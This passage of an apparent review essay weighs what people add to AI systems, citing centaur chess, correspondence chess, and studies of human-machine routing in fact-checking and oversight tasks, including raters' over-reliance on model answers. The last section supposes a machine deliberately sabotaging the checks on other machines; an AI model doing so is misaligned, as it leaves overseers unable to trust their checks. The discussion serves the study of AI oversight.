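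*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers from the same years, using a later engine to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that engine's choice of move. When the ranking used the average size of errors instead, they produced slightly fewer than half of the best performances. The freestyle group included engines playing alone, so the comparison is weaker evidence about human-machine teams than it seems.

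### Knowing the partner or knowing the game

Centaur teams reduced the value of being good at chess. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Their statistical model implies the following effects for a player whose rating is one standard deviation, or about 183 points, higher:

| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
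| Odds of winning rather than drawing | × 2.4 | × 1.02 | No clear effect |
| Odds of losing rather than drawing | × 0.48 | × 0.85 | No clear effect |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |

In centaur chess, being a strong player probably gave some protection against losing, but its small effect on winning could be due to chance. Players also differed in how well they worked with engines, and this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at ordinary chess.

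Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to find out what such a skill might consist of. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players with a rating of 1900, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

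| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, managed by a strong engine with a short search | 0.48 |
| Team, managed by the same engine at its best setting | 0.50 |
| Team, managed by a program trained to pick the better partner | 0.54 |
| Team, managed by a near-perfect chooser | 0.80 |

The strong engine at its deepest setting would have scored 0.94 playing alone. As a manager it raised the team to only about 0.50, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would also play the moves that followed. A brilliant sacrifice is a bad choice if a weaker partner has to play the next move. The trained manager was not given the suggested moves. It predicted from the position which partner should play, having learned from the results of earlier games, and this worked better than chess expertise.

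The benefit shrank when Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both kinds of manager still achieved synergy at the first step up, but neither did with even stronger versions. The near-perfect chooser still gained considerably from a few important moves on which Maia, the weaker partner, was right. But that chooser could simulate the opponent's replies, so no real manager could match it at spotting those moves.

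### What a person adds to a modern engine

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, is the closest thing to centaur chess at the top level today. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes winning the 32nd world championship. He used to win by researching openings and finding strong moves that engines' searches missed, but neural-network engines have mostly removed that advantage. In the championship he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

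Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is very slow manoeuvring while the pawns stay fixed. In one game it took 37 moves to provoke a single weakening pawn advance. The next step of the plan would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn. This suggests that people add very little, but doesn't prove it, because if both engines hardly ever make a losing mistake, most games will be drawn whether or not a person improves some of the moves. A proper test would have centaurs play against the same engines running alone.

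Software now does even the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind program that combines up to ten chess systems with different styles and switches when one gets stuck. It played better than the company's earlier engine, AlphaZero, did alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) concludes that as machines improve, people's contribution can shift from judging moves to managing engines. The DeepMind program suggests that software may soon take over that work too.

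### Checking facts

Language models leave more errors for people to catch than chess engines do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people could improve on a machine that was better than they were at checking facts. The machine checked 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written in reply to users. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as the machine's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

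Human raters got the sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower, and the majority of their votes decided:

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Machine, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

On the 280 sentences, people got about 30 more right than the machine, which is 1.6% of the total. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. But dividing the work at a range of other thresholds also beat using the machine alone.

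The researchers then tested nine ways for the machine to help raters. Showing the machine's reasoning and verdict raised individual raters' accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right but lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked better, because raters could use what the machine had found without having to resist its conclusion. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the machine's verdict was right and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

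When people who saw the quotations decided the 280 sentences, the team reached 91.3%. Part of this gain may be due to practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The team then scored 90.3% with no assistance for the raters. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the machine's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Help that works for beginners can therefore make them less accurate once they have learned the job.

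### A harder mixture of questions

Fact-checking suited routing because the machine was less confident where it was weak, and people's accuracy fell less there than the machine's did. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect across a broader set of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which Rishub Jain also led. The tasks included long texts, graduate-level science, factual questions and conversations that might involve deception.

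The collection had 1,886 questions. The researchers excluded 300 from routing because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was already right on 98.3% of the ones they tested. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to test them. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They also recruited more than 420 people online, without regard to expertise. At least three people answered each question, and a majority vote decided the human answer.

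On the test questions, the machine scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. Only people were right on 8.9%. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 41% | 9% |
| **People wrong** | 28% | 22% |

The ceiling is therefore about 78%, but the best routing rule scored 69.3%. A gain of 0.4 percentage points is about 4 questions out of 952.

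One bottleneck is the small number of errors that people could rescue. Suppose that a rule sends people a share *a* of the questions that only they get right, and a share *b* of those that only the machine gets right. The team's score then changes by

8.9*a* − 27.9*b* percentage points.

This is positive only if *a* is more than about three times *b*. A rule that sent people 60% of the first kind and 5% of the second would gain about 4 points, while one that sent them 60% and 20% would lose a little.

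The other bottleneck is that GPT-5-mini's confidence couldn't separate the two kinds nearly that well. It was often similar for right and wrong answers, and on the questions about deception it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The rules therefore left between 93% and 99% of the questions with the machine. This was sensible given how little information the confidence scores provided, but it meant people had almost nothing to do.

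### Two answers, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more accurate on 191 questions where the machine was least confident. In one condition, people saw the machine's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 of these questions that were in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the machine's 37.7%.

This helped the team less than it helped the people. On the 46 or so of the 122 questions that the machine got right, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points, or about 8 questions. On the other 76, which the machine got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, or about 4 questions. Only the gain on those 76 could raise the ceiling, and it could be due to chance. The researchers call the pattern over-reliance. That seems a little strong, since people did no worse on average where the machine was wrong, but they did tend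 to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

In another condition, the machine split each question into about nine subtasks. It answered those for which its confidence was high, left the rest (about a fifth) to people, and then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts, but fell by 42 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a small number of questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

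The method did not help with the questions about deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the machine produced subtasks about gardening. None of the subtasks was to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge the point that mattered. Dividing a task takes judgement, and when a machine does it badly, the person may not see where the machine is weak.

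On the full test set, neither form of help did better than routing questions to unassisted people, and the team's gain over the machine was never more than 0.4 points. On the low-confidence questions alone, all three kinds of team did significantly better than either partner when the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, but there was no significant difference when they used majority votes.

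These results are weak evidence that people can't help. If the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would have had only a 5.4% chance of detecting it. The raters were not experts, which matters a great deal for graduate-level science. Some of the questions may also have been in GPT-5-mini's training data, because most of them were public. The results also cover only one, fairly small model. A stronger model would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct, though its confidence might better indicate where those errors are.

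### Safety questions

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which Jain also led, makes the first bottleneck look less severe. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of its questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so a routing rule breaks even if it catches rescuable errors at 1.2 times the rate at which it gives away correct answers. But routing by confidence gained nothing on average, so having more rescuable errors is not enough without a reliable way to identify them.

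The 12.7% figure is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. The researchers kept only question sets on which their screening models scored below 70%, since a machine that is nearly always right leaves little room for improvement. Tasks that are hard for machines are a reasonable choice for studying oversight, but they don't represent what people use AI for.

Shi and colleagues tried improved versions of both kinds of help. Raters now saw three candidate answers in random order, and the machine had to explain how each subtask related to the main question. People's overall accuracy changed little, but the pattern beneath it got worse for the team:

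| | Accuracy where the machine was wrong | Change where the machine was right |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People relied too much on the machine and lost the answers that had made them useful. In a set of conversations that tested whether a model was lying, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the correct one only 11% of the time when the machine had ranked a wrong answer first. They couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong answer itself must have been persuasive. With subtasks, the machine often filled in nearly everything in advance, which left people to review its work. The researchers did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, and on two sets of questions the assistants couldn't search the web, although the machine they were measured against could. But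 the drop is large and appeared with both methods.

The researchers also tried to solve the routing problem by training small programs to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether its answer was right. Some of these programs helped on some sets of questions, but none consistently beat the better partner. The study therefore changes the estimate of how much people could contribute to checking AI systems, but the practical result is much the same as Xu and colleagues found. The fact-checking study, where the machine's confidence was informative and people received help that did not include its verdict, is still more encouraging.

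### When the machine is better at everything

So far, the person has been useful only by being right where the machine is wrong. A person can also be useful by saving the machine's time. Suppose that there are 100 cases of each of two types:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 95 | 70 |
| Person right | 80 | 68 |

Suppose a team has 100 cases of type A and 100 of type B. The machine would get 95 of the type A cases and 70 of the type B cases right, and the person would get 80 and 68. If the machine can take only 100 cases, it should take type A and leave type B to the person, because its lead is 15 cases on type A and only 2 on type B. The team then gets 95 + 68 = 163 right, compared with 80 + 70 = 150 under the opposite division.

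Economists call this comparative advantage. The person has no absolute advantage, but gives up less by doing type B than the machine would. The same reasoning explains why a surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still employ one.

The best division of work depends on how many cases the machine can take. If it can take all 200, it gets 95 + 70 = 165 right alone, and the person adds nothing to accuracy. If it can take only 150, it should take all of type A and half of type B, and the person should take the other half of type B, for a total of 95 + 35 + 34 = 164. Each type B case that moves from the person to the machine adds just 0.02 correct answers on average. Moving 100 of them is worthwhile only if the machine's extra cost is less than the cost of the person's time plus the value of two more correct answers.

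Comparative advantage gives people work for as long as machines are scarce or expensive compared with people. Software is easier to copy than a robot or a hospital scanner, so for many tasks the limit is the price of computing. If that price falls, there may no longer be a reason to involve a person, even though the person is as capable as before.

The example also treats all cases of a type alike. The team can beat 165 if the person is right on some type B cases where the machine is wrong, and if a signal identifies those cases in advance so that they can be routed to the person. The last two studies failed to find such a signal.

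### Reasons to keep a person anyway

The best-measured reason to keep a person involved is that they may have information the machine lacks. Clinical histories that the program did not have made radiologists more accurate in the chest X-ray experiment, and reported symptoms prompted many recalls in the Swedish screening trial. But this advantage comes from the information itself, so if a clinic enters the symptoms into the record and the machine can use them, the person's contribution may shrink to collecting them. The advantage should last longest where people know things that nobody writes down.

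The case for leaving judgments about values to people rests mostly on argument. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than machines about human preferences, and that those preferences change and have to apply to new situations. This is convincing when people state their own wishes, such as what kind of holiday they want. It is less convincing when paid raters judge what other people would want or what is fair, because they can be wrong. On a large share of the bias and fairness questions in Shi and colleagues' study, the machine was right and people were wrong, at least according to the reference answers. People may also exercise some of their authority over values without looking at individual cases, for instance by writing the rules that a machine follows.

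Accountability is another argument for keeping a person involved, though none of these studies measured it. A hospital or a court may want a named person to answer for a decision, and Jain and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain systems. But a person who approves everything provides little more than a signature. To prevent errors, the person needs the time and information to find them and the authority to overrule the machine. If the aim is instead to have someone who can explain, apologise or compensate, accuracy is a poor measure of the person's value.

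Finally, machines tend to share errors with one another. Shi and colleagues measured this. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. If two partners are each wrong on a share *p* of the questions and their errors have a correlation of *φ*, both are wrong on

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 35%, a person and a model both get about 22% of questions wrong, and two models both get about 26% wrong. So adding a person to a model covers about 4 more questions in every 100 than adding a second model. The ceilings in the study fit this estimate, at 78–79% for a person with either model and 75% for the two models together.

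These are still ceilings, and a second model is much cheaper to consult than three people. We can also learn little from the average correlation about the errors that matter most. Jain and colleagues argue that a team of people and machines would be harder to fool than either alone, and that a machine might one day deliberately sabotage the checks on other machines. If so, more machines of the same kind could make the checking look thorough while all missing the same thing. No result here measures how well people would catch such a failure, though unassisted raters judged correctly 89.7% of the time on plans for unsafe actions. Their accuracy fell to 81.2% when they saw the machine's candidate answers and 84.9% when they worked through its subtasks.
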